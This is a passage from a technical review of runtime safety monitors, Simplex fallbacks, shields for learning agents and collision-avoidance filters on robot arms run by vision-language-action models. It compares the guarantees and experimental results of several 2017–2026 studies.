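| Stopping time: brake to a standstill | 0.50 s | 25 cm |
| Total | 0.70 s | 45 cm |

A monitor that reacts 5 cm from the wall would be too late for this robot, which could hit the wall at full speed before the motors began to brake. Even with no delay, it would hit at about 0.9 metres a second. With the delays in the table, a 5 cm limit is enough only at speeds up to 0.2 metres a second. The limit has to apply to the distance from the front of the robot, but a LiDAR measures the distance from itself.

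A faster monitor can eliminate only part of this distance. Doubling the scan rate would shorten it by 5 cm, while halving the robot's speed would reduce the total from 45 cm to about 16 cm.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, in which a system switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one, as Auto GCAS does. The system must switch while the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe. For the robot in the example, the trusted controller is braking. At speed v, the switch must happen before the distance to the nearest obstacle falls below 0.2v + v²/4 metres. A barrier function can also serve as the switching rule.

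In aviation, this approach is usually called runtime assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the F3269 standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and broadened it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. It covers aircraft with a "complex function", such as a learned autopilot, that engineers cannot assure by conventional methods. A safety monitor watches this function, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches a predefined limit. Developers then focus their most rigorous checks on the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and their input data.

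The approach depends on the monitor receiving good data. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also put a Simplex layer around learned controllers. They want perception components to report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful observation as fact. Otherwise, a monitor could treat an unseen obstacle as free space.

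The fallback's proof assumes a model of the machine. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, generates monitors that check whether the real system still fits that model. The engineer first proves that a model of the controller and the physics is safe. ModelPlex then derives conditions that measured states must meet for the proof to apply. One monitor checks whether the model allows the change between successive states. Another checks whether the model permits the controller's command, and a third checks whether the command will remain safe under bounded disturbances until the next check.

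Suppose the proof for the robot assumes braking of at least 2 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second of full braking from 1 metre per second, the speed should be at most 0.8 metres per second. If it is 0.9, the floor is slippery, and the robot needs 50 cm to stop instead of 25. The monitor has detected that the proof no longer applies, but it cannot shorten the stopping distance. A robot that started braking 25 cm from a wall would hit it at about 0.7 metres per second. The check would have helped only if an earlier, routine stop had revealed the slippery floor.

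### Letting the safety layer use unverified information

A fallback that can only stop the machine may stop it too often. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for cars. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a neural network drives while a simple geometric program searches LiDAR data for obstacles. The program provably detects every obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. From this, the designers calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car, but it cannot tell one lane from another, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

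Bansal and colleagues add communication in both directions. The safety layer can send the main planner the obstacle's location and request a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes only if that plan is unsafe too. The safety layer can also use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignore the rest.

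Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that it may use unverified outputs that are independent of the function it protects, meaning that neither feeds into the other. In their model, if the network fails only at detecting obstacles, the car is as safe as it would be under Perception Simplex. They prohibit the safety layer from using outputs that feed into obstacle detection, because one error in such an output could cause errors in both the network's obstacle detection and the safety layer.

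The new design is riskier than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes a system failure 10% of the time, an unprotected obstacle error does so 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. If both errors occur, the risk is 55% without a safety layer, 10% with Perception Simplex and 32.5% with the new design. Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. They compare lane detection to brakes, which must also work for the car to be safe. The comparison is questionable because engineers can verify brakes far more thoroughly than a neural network. In the main experiments, both detectors were part of the same network and used the same cameras and LiDAR, so fog or glare could disturb both.

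Bansal and colleagues tested lane information in a driving simulator without other traffic. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with either Perception Simplex or the design that uses lane information. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed, but the car finished its route in one run out of ten under Perception Simplex and seven out of ten with lane information. In a different simulator, sending obstacle positions to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues never tested lane information and obstacle positions together in the same driving system. Their guarantee also assumes that sensors work and that obstacles do not move.

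### A monitor that paralysed the robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, found a serious flaw in how they tested their safety layer, which checked every command to simulated robot arms against limits on speed, position and force. On each of six tasks, they ran 50 episodes with the layer and 50 without it, deliberately inserting unsafe commands. On the five tasks with one arm, the layer removed between 98% and 100% of the violations and took less than 0.03 milliseconds per command.

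The layer achieved this mainly by stopping the arms. Qin and colleagues configured a forbidden zone 10 cm wide, and the software added an 8 cm margin on each side, which put a 26 cm square in the middle of the area the arm had to cross. Whenever the monitored point was inside the square, the layer replaced the entire command with zero, even if the command would have moved the arm out. It discarded 75% to 100% of commands, depending on the task, and the robots completed none of the six tasks.

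The share of discarded commands is better evidence that the layer paralysed the robots than the zero success rate is, because the controllers almost never succeeded without the layer either. Four tasks used untrained controllers that could not have succeeded anyway, and a trained controller on a fifth task also failed without the layer. On the remaining task, which used two arms, the success rate without the layer was 2%, or one episode out of 50.

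Qin and colleagues also found a wiring error in their original test. The program looked for the gripper's position in a data field that no other program filled, so it used the default position, which was inside the forbidden zone. The layer therefore blocked every command, wherever the arm was. The original test had recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task, and a layer that always stops the robot would have had no violations.

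The layer removed only 35% of violations on the two-armed task, partly because it monitored just one arm. The check labelled as a 20-newton force limit measured the size of the movement command, not force, so it was in effect a second speed limit.

### What a test of a monitor must measure

Qin and colleagues conclude that a test must show both that the safety mechanism acted and that the machine still does its job. They recommend that, before any attacks, engineers run a movement they know is safe and useful to check that the monitor allows it. The controller must be able to complete the task without the monitor, because otherwise the test cannot show how much the monitor interferes with the task.

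The Safe-ROS experiments have a similar weakness, because a monitor that never let the robot move would also have prevented every collision with the barrels. Reporting how many missions the robot completed with and without the safety system would have shown whether the system was too restrictive.

A runtime monitor cannot report that a robot will never finish, because a rule that something must "eventually" happen is never violated in finite time. Designers can instead set a deadline for the mission or search for dead ends before deployment. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes high-level decision programs for robots that were generated automatically from temporal-logic rules. Some of these programs satisfied their formal specification but could enter loops from which the robot could no longer reach its goal. This can happen when the specification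 tolerates endless retries or relies on assumptions that do not always hold. The researchers therefore added a check that searches each program's possible states and rejects the program if it finds such a loop. The check is feasible because the programs have a finite number of states.

A test should also measure how long the machine takes to stop after a hazard appears and how far from the obstacle it stops. It should include the worst timing, when the hazard appears just after a scan. Testers need an independent measurement of the machine's position, because a monitor that shares a faulty sensor with the controller can wrongly report that the machine is safe. Comparing this measurement with the monitor's input would also have exposed the wiring error that Qin and colleagues found.

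False alarms and missed hazards should be counted separately. If a monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly reports a hazard in one check out of 10,000, it will stop the robot about 3.6 times an hour. Operators may then switch the monitor off, as pilots might have done with an overcautious Auto GCAS. Raising the alarm threshold reduces these stops but can make the monitor miss more real hazards.

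The number of runs limits what testers can conclude about missed hazards. Ten runs without a collision, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence, even if the runs are independent. The runs also repeated a single scenario, with a stationary obstacle in clear weather, so they provide no evidence about rain, moving traffic or a failed sensor.

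## Shields: blocking the unsafe actions of a learning agent

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they do, and some may lead to a crash. A shield is a safety filter, computed in advance from a model with finitely many states, that blocks or replaces unsafe actions during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents from Bloem's earlier work on enforcing safety rules while a program runs.

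### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four simulated tasks. One task used two small grid worlds, in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot was not allowed to stay for more than two steps, and the other had a moving opponent to avoid. In a driving task, a car had to circle a block without hitting the walls. The other two tasks were the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry.

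Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, whereas an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster on these three tasks, partly because they could learn from blocked actions without suffering the consequences. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. Large penalties for unsafe actions were a poor substitute for a shield on one of the grids, where an unshielded agent trained with them never reached the best score.

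These tasks were easy to model. In the grid worlds, the shield's model matched the simulated world exactly.

### A game against the environment

The water tank shows how software computes a shield. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether or not the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save energy, but the shield needs no information about energy.

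The computer treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses the valve's position and its opponent, the environment, chooses any flow that the model permits. The agent loses if the tank overflows or runs dry, or if the valve changes too soon. If the level is 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, the level could reach 100, so the agent may lose whatever it does. The same is true at 96 litres if the valve must stay open for two more seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres starts three seconds of inflow, which could also raise the level to 100, so the shield blocks opening it at any level above 93.

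In general, the computer starts with all states that break no rule. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, and repeats this until no more states are removed. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the recoverable set of the finite model. In each state, the shield allows the actions that keep the system in the winning region whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game had 602 states, and the agent could win from most of them.

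The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real system might do. If a fault in the pipe let in 5 litres a second, the guarantee would no longer hold. Under the rules of the game, the agent wins once the environment leaves the model, so the shield would then allow every action. A separate monitor, such as one generated by ModelPlex, would have to detect the fault.

### Offering a menu or correcting a choice

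A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, in which case the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

The corrective version works with a finished controller that cannot take a list of safe actions as input. During training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a correction. Penalizing the agent for the unsafe action does not guarantee that it will stop choosing it. If the agent instead receives the reward of the replacement action, it has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield turns them into safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that with either method the shield must stay in place after training.

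### Safe and permissive, until every action carries a risk

A classical shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, provided that the model is correct. It is also as permissive as possible, because it blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a violation the agent could no longer prevent. It therefore never interferes with an agent that already behaves safely in every case the model permits. One check per step is enough to ensure both safety and permissiveness, since every state in the winning region has at least one action that stays inside it.

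This fails when no action is completely safe. Suppose gusts give every action of a delivery drone a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a crash. The environment can then force a crash from every state, so the winning region is empty and the shield has no action to allow.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields for such cases in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Their version of the classical shield allows only actions that keep the agent's risk of failure as low as possible. If one action leaves a risk of 1 in a million and another 1.1 in a million, the shield blocks the second. This can be very restrictive even when a risk-free route exists. On a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, the shield allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent trained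 purely for reward.

### A local limit does not limit the total

The δ-shield, an earlier and more practical design, allows some extra risk at each step. For each action, it compares the lowest risk of failure the agent could still achieve after taking that action with the lowest risk achievable from the current state. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows an action if the first risk is at most twice the second.

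An example from Heck and colleagues shows why this rule does not limit the total risk. A robot passes three points in a row. At each of the first two, it can take a safe path or a shortcut with a 10% chance of failure. At the third, a 10% chance of failure is unavoidable. If the total risk must not exceed 20%, the robot can take one shortcut, which brings the total to 19%, but not both, which would bring it to 27.1%.

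The δ-shield allows both shortcuts. At the first point, the shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. The calculation at the second point gives the same result, because it ignores the shortcut the robot has already taken. With ten such points before the last one, the shield would allow every shortcut, and the total risk would be 69%.

The rule can also be too strict. If the safest action carries no risk, any multiple of that risk is also zero, so the δ-shield allows no more than the classical one. A variant that allows a fixed amount of extra risk, instead of multiplying the lowest risk by a fixed factor, avoids this problem, but it does not limit the total risk either.

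### Why no shield can have both properties

The shortcut example suggests that a shield should keep a record of the risks already taken. Memory helps, but Heck and colleagues prove it is not enough. For any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

Suppose the permitted probability of a crash is 0.5, and the wind blows a drone into the left or the right yard with equal probability. In each yard, the drone can fly around the building safely or take a shortcut that always ends in a crash. A drone that takes the shortcut in either yard alone crashes half the time, which is within the limit. A drone that takes it in both yards always crashes.

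Suppose the drone is in the left yard and chooses the shortcut. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it may be interfering with a drone that would have flown safely in the right yard and so stayed within the limit. If the shield allows the shortcut, it must block it in the right yard, which interferes with a drone that takes the shortcut only there. More computation cannot solve this, because the limit applies to everything the drone might have done, and the shield has information about only one flight.

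A shield must therefore assume something about the branches the agent did not visit. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have chosen the safest actions there. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching that point, and intervenes once the sum exceeds the allowance. This shield never blocks an agent that is within the limit, but it does not guarantee that the agent stays within it. In the two yards, each shortcut adds exactly 0.5 on its own, so the shield allows both and the drone always crashes.

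The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would take the most dangerous actions in the unvisited branches, and makes it compensate by acting safely first. This guarantees that the agent stays within the limit but blocks the shortcut in both yards.

In the example with three points in a row, suppose the robot tosses a coin at the first point to choose between the safe path and the shortcut. This raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 14.5%, which is under the 20% limit, so the optimistic shield allows it. The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 27.1%, and requires choices that reduce it by 7.1 percentage points to reach the limit. The coin toss reduces it by only 4.05 points, so the pessimistic shield blocks it.

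A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It guarantees the limit, and allowing any more behaviour would break that guarantee. In the two yards, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only on the left and another only on the right. A third allows it with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. The designer must choose one, and each excludes some drones that would have met the limit.

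### Building a shield from experience

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but have no algorithm that computes one directly. They approach it step by step, starting with the classical shield. They take an action that the shield blocked, together with the history that led to it, and calculate the worst total risk if the shield allowed it. If that risk is within the limit, the shield allows the action from then on. The order matters because actions allowed early leave less of the allowed risk for later ones.

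The data can come from logs (offline) or from the agent's own runs (online). In the online version, the shield may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could allow the shortcut in whichever yard the drone had reached, and the drone would always crash.

The experiments used four simulated models with 15 to about 87,000 states, including two grids on which a drone delivers goods. Three agents (one greedy for reward, one cautious and one random) faced limits on the total risk of failure that ranged from 1% to 20%. These are the results for the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid, which has 1,859 states:

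| Shield | Risk, limit 20% | Actions allowed | Risk, limit 1% | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield, fixed increase | 24.0% | 100% | 0.1% | 21.1% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Built offline | 20.0% | 65.6% | 1.0% | 21.8% |

At the 20% limit, the shield built offline used the whole allowance and let through about three times as many actions as the classical shield. The δ-shield had no effect, so the agent exceeded the limit. In another model, of a device that serves requests on battery power, the δ-shield let the greedy agent fail 47.9% of the time under a 1% limit. The pessimistic shield was as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield was no better than the δ-shield.

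The new shields helped the greedy agent much less at the 1% limit, where they allowed barely more of its actions than the classical shield did. The cautious agent gained more on the same grid, where the share of its actions allowed rose from 55.4% to 83.0%. But even a 1% risk per delivery would be far too high for a drone that could injure someone, and nobody has shown how permissive the shields would remain at a limit of one in a million.

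The shields needed modest computing resources. The slowest checked about 700 actions a second in a Python prototype, and none used more than 500 megabytes of memory. However, the shields built from data often needed tens of thousands of construction steps to approach their best performance. The proofs also assume that the designer knows every probability in the model exactly.

### Learning the model first

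For a real machine, those probabilities have to be estimated from data. The obvious method is to use how often each outcome occurred and compute a shield as if these estimates were exact. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such shields often broke the required limit when the samples were small or moderate.

The robust shield uses a range for each probability and assumes the worst value in the range. If all the ranges contain the true values, any agent that obeys the shield meets the limit on total risk over the run. The ranges all contain the true values with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. The remaining 5% is the risk that the guarantee does not apply, in addition to the risk of failure that the limit permits.

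The method avoids the problem of the two yards by requiring the agent to also tell the shield, at each step, how it divides its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. Before the wind blows, the drone could assign the full allowance to the left yard and none to the right. The shield would then allow the shortcut on the left and block it on the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that such a shield excludes essentially no behaviour that is safe under the worst-case probabilities. This does not contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues, which covers shields that receive only the agent's past and current choices.

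The method needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, so the researchers used a simulator. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action, in two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. The robust shields met their limits, and the agents' rewards grew with the number of samples. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety figure is an average over three training runs with only 15 test runs each, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

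Sampling also cannot prove that something never happens. The designer must therefore know which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Otherwise, even after 20,000 trials of an action without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for that action alone includes failure probabilities up to about 1 in 5,400. In the worst case, a robot that acts 100 times a second would then fail about once a minute. If the samples come from a simulator, the guarantee covers the real robot only as far as the simulator's probabilities match reality.

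### Learning the shield and the task together

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) object to collecting the data first because this does not address safety during the collection. Their shield operates from the start and changes as the agent gathers data. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

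A cautious shield may block the actions that would show it to be too cautious. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action, so the agent gathers no more data about it. An optimistic shield uses the 10% estimate and allows the action, but the agent may then exceed the limit while it learns.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of the robust shield. At each step, the shield checks whether the agent can keep the risk over a fixed number of future steps below a threshold. If no action passes, it allows actions nearly as safe as the safest one. To save computation, it ignores the risk the agent has already taken, so, like the δ-shield, it does not bound the risk of a whole run. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can reach states in which even the short-term limit no longer holds.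 Their method covers finite-state models, and they tested it in simulated environments.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), by contrast, needs no model and works with continuous states. It gives the agent a budget for the expected total cost of unsafe events. A neural network, the critic, estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the agent's intended action probabilities would exceed the budget, the shield shifts probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost.

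The expected cost then exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount on future costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the cost can exceed the budget by up to 2, and the budgets in the experiments were 5 and 10. Measuring Δ requires knowing the true costs in every state. Even with a perfect critic, the guarantee limits only average harm, which is the weakest of the three promises and permits single disasters. The proof that the shield does not exclude the best policy covers only environments without randomness.

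The tests used six simulated robot tasks, such as running under a speed limit and steering a small car around hazards. *PROSH* stayed under the cost limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the two tasks with hazards, it was much safer than most of the other methods, but its costs sometimes exceeded the limit. The one other method that remained safe on those tasks received almost no reward.

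### Judging whole manoeuvres

A shield that checks one action at a time can miss later dangers unless it has a model of what follows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that evaluates whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. Written safety rules give the probability that each step is safe, and a critic learns from these probabilities and the agent's experience how likely the whole manoeuvre is to be safe.

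The shield uses this probability to make unsafe manoeuvres less likely, without blocking them. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by the manoeuvre's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 90% of the time an agent chooses a manoeuvre with a 10% chance of being safe, and otherwise chooses one with a 99% chance. After the correction, it still chooses the dangerous manoeuvre 48% of the time. Ascari and colleagues prove that the safety value of each manoeuvre is well defined if every manoeuvre ends within a fixed number of steps, but their proof does not bound how often the agent fails.

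The tests used two small grid maps with four manoeuvres, one for each compass direction. On one map, inertia made the agent repeat its previous move 30% of the time. The rules were correct and the sensors had no noise. On the larger map, an agent whose critic had trained beforehand committed almost no violations. When the critic learned alongside the agent, violations were 87% lower than for an agent that chose among the same manoeuvres without a shield, and 83% lower than for one that learned under a conventional penalty for unsafe behaviour. For a real vehicle, the critic's advance training would have to happen somewhere that violations do no harm.

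### Continuous movement and hidden states

The largest model in the experiments by Heck and colleagues had about 87,000 states. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds. Dividing each into only ten values gives a trillion states, more than ten million times as many, even without any objects or people in the model.

A shield can ignore anything that does not affect safety. In the first experiments, the car's shield needed data only on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield remains safe when it uses such a simplified, finite model of a system with infinitely many states. But someone has to construct the simplified model, and the learned probabilities must hold for it.

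Dividing continuous space into cells can also make a shield far too cautious. Suppose a model divides a corridor into cells one metre long, and a robot moves at 1 metre a second with 100 control steps a second. At any step, the robot might be at the end of its cell, so a worst-case model must allow it to enter the next one. The model does not record where in the new cell the robot is, so it must allow the same again at the next step. The modelled robot can therefore travel at 100 metres a second. The designer can use smaller cells, which multiplies the number of states, or let the shield decide less often, but then something else must keep the robot safe between decisions. Control barrier functions avoid this problem because they work directly with continuous positions and speeds.

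A shield also needs to know which state the machine is in. In Seaquest, the agent played from screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A robot's shield cannot read the true state this way. If a pedestrian may be standing behind a parked van, a strictly safe shield must allow only actions that are safe whether or not the pedestrian is there. Researchers have built shields that work with partial observations, but these need a model of what the sensors can miss as well as of how the machine moves.

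## Safety filters on robot arms run by vision-language-action models

The F-16's filter compared the aircraft's measured position with limits that engineers had set in advance. A robot arm at a cluttered table has only camera images, and neural networks have to work out from them which objects the arm must not touch. Any safety proof then depends on those networks, which nobody has verified.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into robot movements. It learns from recorded demonstrations and has no explicit rule against knocking over a glass on the way to the bowl. AEGIS, a design from December 2025, adds a barrier-function filter to the output of a VLA model without retraining the model. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS as the first design to combine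 the two.

### From an instruction to a keep-out zone

At the start of a task, a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) receives the instruction and a camera image. It has to name the one object most likely to get in the arm's way, such as "red milk carton". An object detector then draws a box around the best match for that phrase in the image. Depth data from two camera positions turn the contents of the box into a cloud of points in space.

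The software then cleans the point cloud by discarding points outside the work area and the 20% of points farthest from the centre, and keeping only the largest cluster. It fits the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, 12 by 24 by 22 cm, encloses the gripper assembly.

The safety margin h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. To calculate it, the filter places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures how far the obstacle's ellipsoid is from the plane. If the ellipsoids are on opposite sides of a plane, they cannot touch. The filter keeps turning the plane towards the angle that gives the greatest distance.

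A quadratic program runs 20 times a second and picks the command that satisfies the barrier condition, with α = 10 per second, and is closest to the VLA model's command. With this α, the filter doesn't slow a gripper approaching the obstacle at 20 cm per second until the margin is 2 cm. The calculation takes 0.36 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the VLA model takes.

### What the theorem covers

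Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper assembly will not collide with the obstacle, assuming "accurate safety assessment, precise point cloud filtering, and complete obstacle representation". This means the vision-language model must name the right object, the point cloud filtering must not remove parts of that object, and each ellipsoid must fully enclose what it represents. The gripper must also start clear of the obstacle and move as the safety filter's simple motion model predicts.

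The proof covers the gripper assembly and one obstacle. It does not cover the forearm, the elbow or a second glass on the table.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in which objects rarely get in the arm's way. They added an everyday object as an obstacle to each of 16 tasks, placing it near the target in Level I and across the arm's path in Level II. They ran each of the 32 scenarios 50 times with varied object positions, 1,600 episodes in total. The benchmark counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than about a millimetre, and the episode continues afterwards.

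AEGIS ran behind π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence. The tests also included OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA model, without a filter. In one setting the models could only move the gripper, and in the other they could also rotate it:

| | Collision-free, moving only | Task completed, moving only | Collision-free, with rotation | Task completed, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 26.2% |
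| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Hu and colleagues report an average of 5.7% for OpenVLA-OFT with rotation, but their figures for the four groups of tasks average 11.3%.

The filter made collision-free episodes about four times as common, and the arm also completed more tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle that then blocks its target. On the longest tasks, however, the filter with rotation reduced the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%.

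Collisions still occurred in 22% of episodes without rotation and in 31% with it (about 500 of the 1,600). In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran the published AEGIS code with a different vision-language model and also found collisions in 31% of episodes.

Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real arm, with two tasks and two arrangements of obstacles for each. The arm hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it. The paper does not report the number of trials, so the experiment shows that the filter can work with real cameras but not how often it fails.

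### How a filter with a proof can still collide

A collision means that one of the theorem's assumptions was false or that something the theorem does not cover was involved. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, the detector may misplace the box, or the cleaning may shrink the obstacle.

For example, the cleaning could remove the points on a mug's handle because they are far from the centre. If the mug's body is 8 cm wide, the smallest ellipsoid around it is about 10 cm wide at the middle. A handle that sticks out 3 cm would extend about 2 cm beyond the ellipsoid, and the gripper could hit it while the filter still calculated a positive margin. Hu and colleagues plot the margin during one run and point out that it never reached zero, which confirms that the quadratic program kept the two ellipsoids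 apart but not that the ellipsoids were in the right place.

Small errors in an ellipsoid's position matter too, because the filter may not act until the margin is 2 cm, and the median error in the ellipsoid's centre in Agarwal's version of the system was also 2 cm. These errors reduced the filter's benefit less than this comparison suggests, because the ellipsoids are larger than the objects inside them. When Agarwal deliberately shifted the obstacle's ellipsoid by 2.5 cm, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 5 cm it kept 73%.

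Perception errors explain only some of the collisions. When Agarwal's filter guarded only the gripper, collisions occurred in 31.3% of episodes. Giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and position from the simulator reduced this to 21.9%, and guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced it to 14.4%.

Agarwal identifies several gaps in the safety guarantee that remain even with perfect perception. The arm holds each command for a twentieth of a second, but the proof assumes continuous correction. The filter can only estimate how the forearm will move, because a separate controller chooses the joint movements that produce a given gripper movement. No ellipsoid covers the elbow or the upper arm. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the software executes the VLA model's original command. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and claims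 no guarantee for the deployed system.

### Guarding more of the arm and following moving obstacles

AEGIS protects only the gripper and assumes that the obstacle stays still. Agarwal's filter relaxes both restrictions. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one condition to the quadratic program. To follow a moving obstacle, the software tracks a patch of pixels on it and shifts the obstacle's ellipsoid every fifth control step. The ellipsoid keeps its original shape and orientation, so the method assumes that the obstacle does not rotate much. An obstacle moving at 5 cm a second, as in the tests, travels 1.25 cm between updates, and the barrier condition does not account for this movement.

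The tests covered six conditions, from a stationary obstacle to one that moved 30 cm away. On average, the unfiltered π0.5 model collided in 65.6% of episodes, AEGIS in 35.7% and the new filter in 27.3%. The new filter also completed more tasks without a collision than AEGIS (50.4% against 44.9%), but this difference was not statistically significant. In six of 624 episodes in one condition, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object.

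Agarwal ran four tasks on a small physical arm, each four times with the filter and four times without it. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of the 16 filtered runs and 11 of the 16 unfiltered ones. With so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter on could be from about 4% to 46%.

### Treating everything except the target as an obstacle

A filter that guards one named object can miss the others. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that instead guards the gripper against every movable object it detects except the one the arm is about to grasp or use.

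KNOWS finds that object by reading the VLA model's attention, a set of weights that indicate which parts of the image influence the next action. Park and colleagues found that one small component of π0.5, which they selected using only four episodes, reliably gave the most weight to the current target. Reading this component's attention takes less than a millisecond, so KNOWS can update the target at every step, whereas AEGIS chooses its obstacle once at the start. If the attention does not clearly favour one object, the filter treats all of them as obstacles.

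Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which obstacles move into the arm's way. For comparison, they used a filter that received the position of one obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The average collision rates, calculated from their results for the four groups of tasks, are:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III (moving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87.6% | 77.0% | 76.3% |
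| One obstacle, fixed at the start | 17.8% | 23.9% | 70.8% |
| KNOWS | 23.6% | 31.3% | 26.9% |

The fixed filter was nearly useless against moving obstacles, but it did better than KNOWS when nothing moved. KNOWS has to identify and track every object from images, and if it mistakes an obstacle for the target, it removes the protection for that obstacle.

KNOWS also lacks a formal safety proof, because its simplified barrier condition does not always guarantee a separating plane. Park and colleagues describe the condition as a practical margin. The filter protects only the gripper. If no command satisfies the conditions, the filter stops the arm, which is safer than executing the original command but does not help if the obstacle is still moving towards the arm. The filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per step on average in a 50-millisecond control cycle, which leaves almost no time for slower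 steps.

### Correcting a movement while the model plans it

A filter that corrects each command after the VLA model outputs it can push the arm into positions where the model performs badly. Hu and colleagues saw the AEGIS filter lift the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the model sometimes behaved erratically and failed to return to its task. AEGIS in effect relies on the model being able to continue from wherever the filter leaves the arm.

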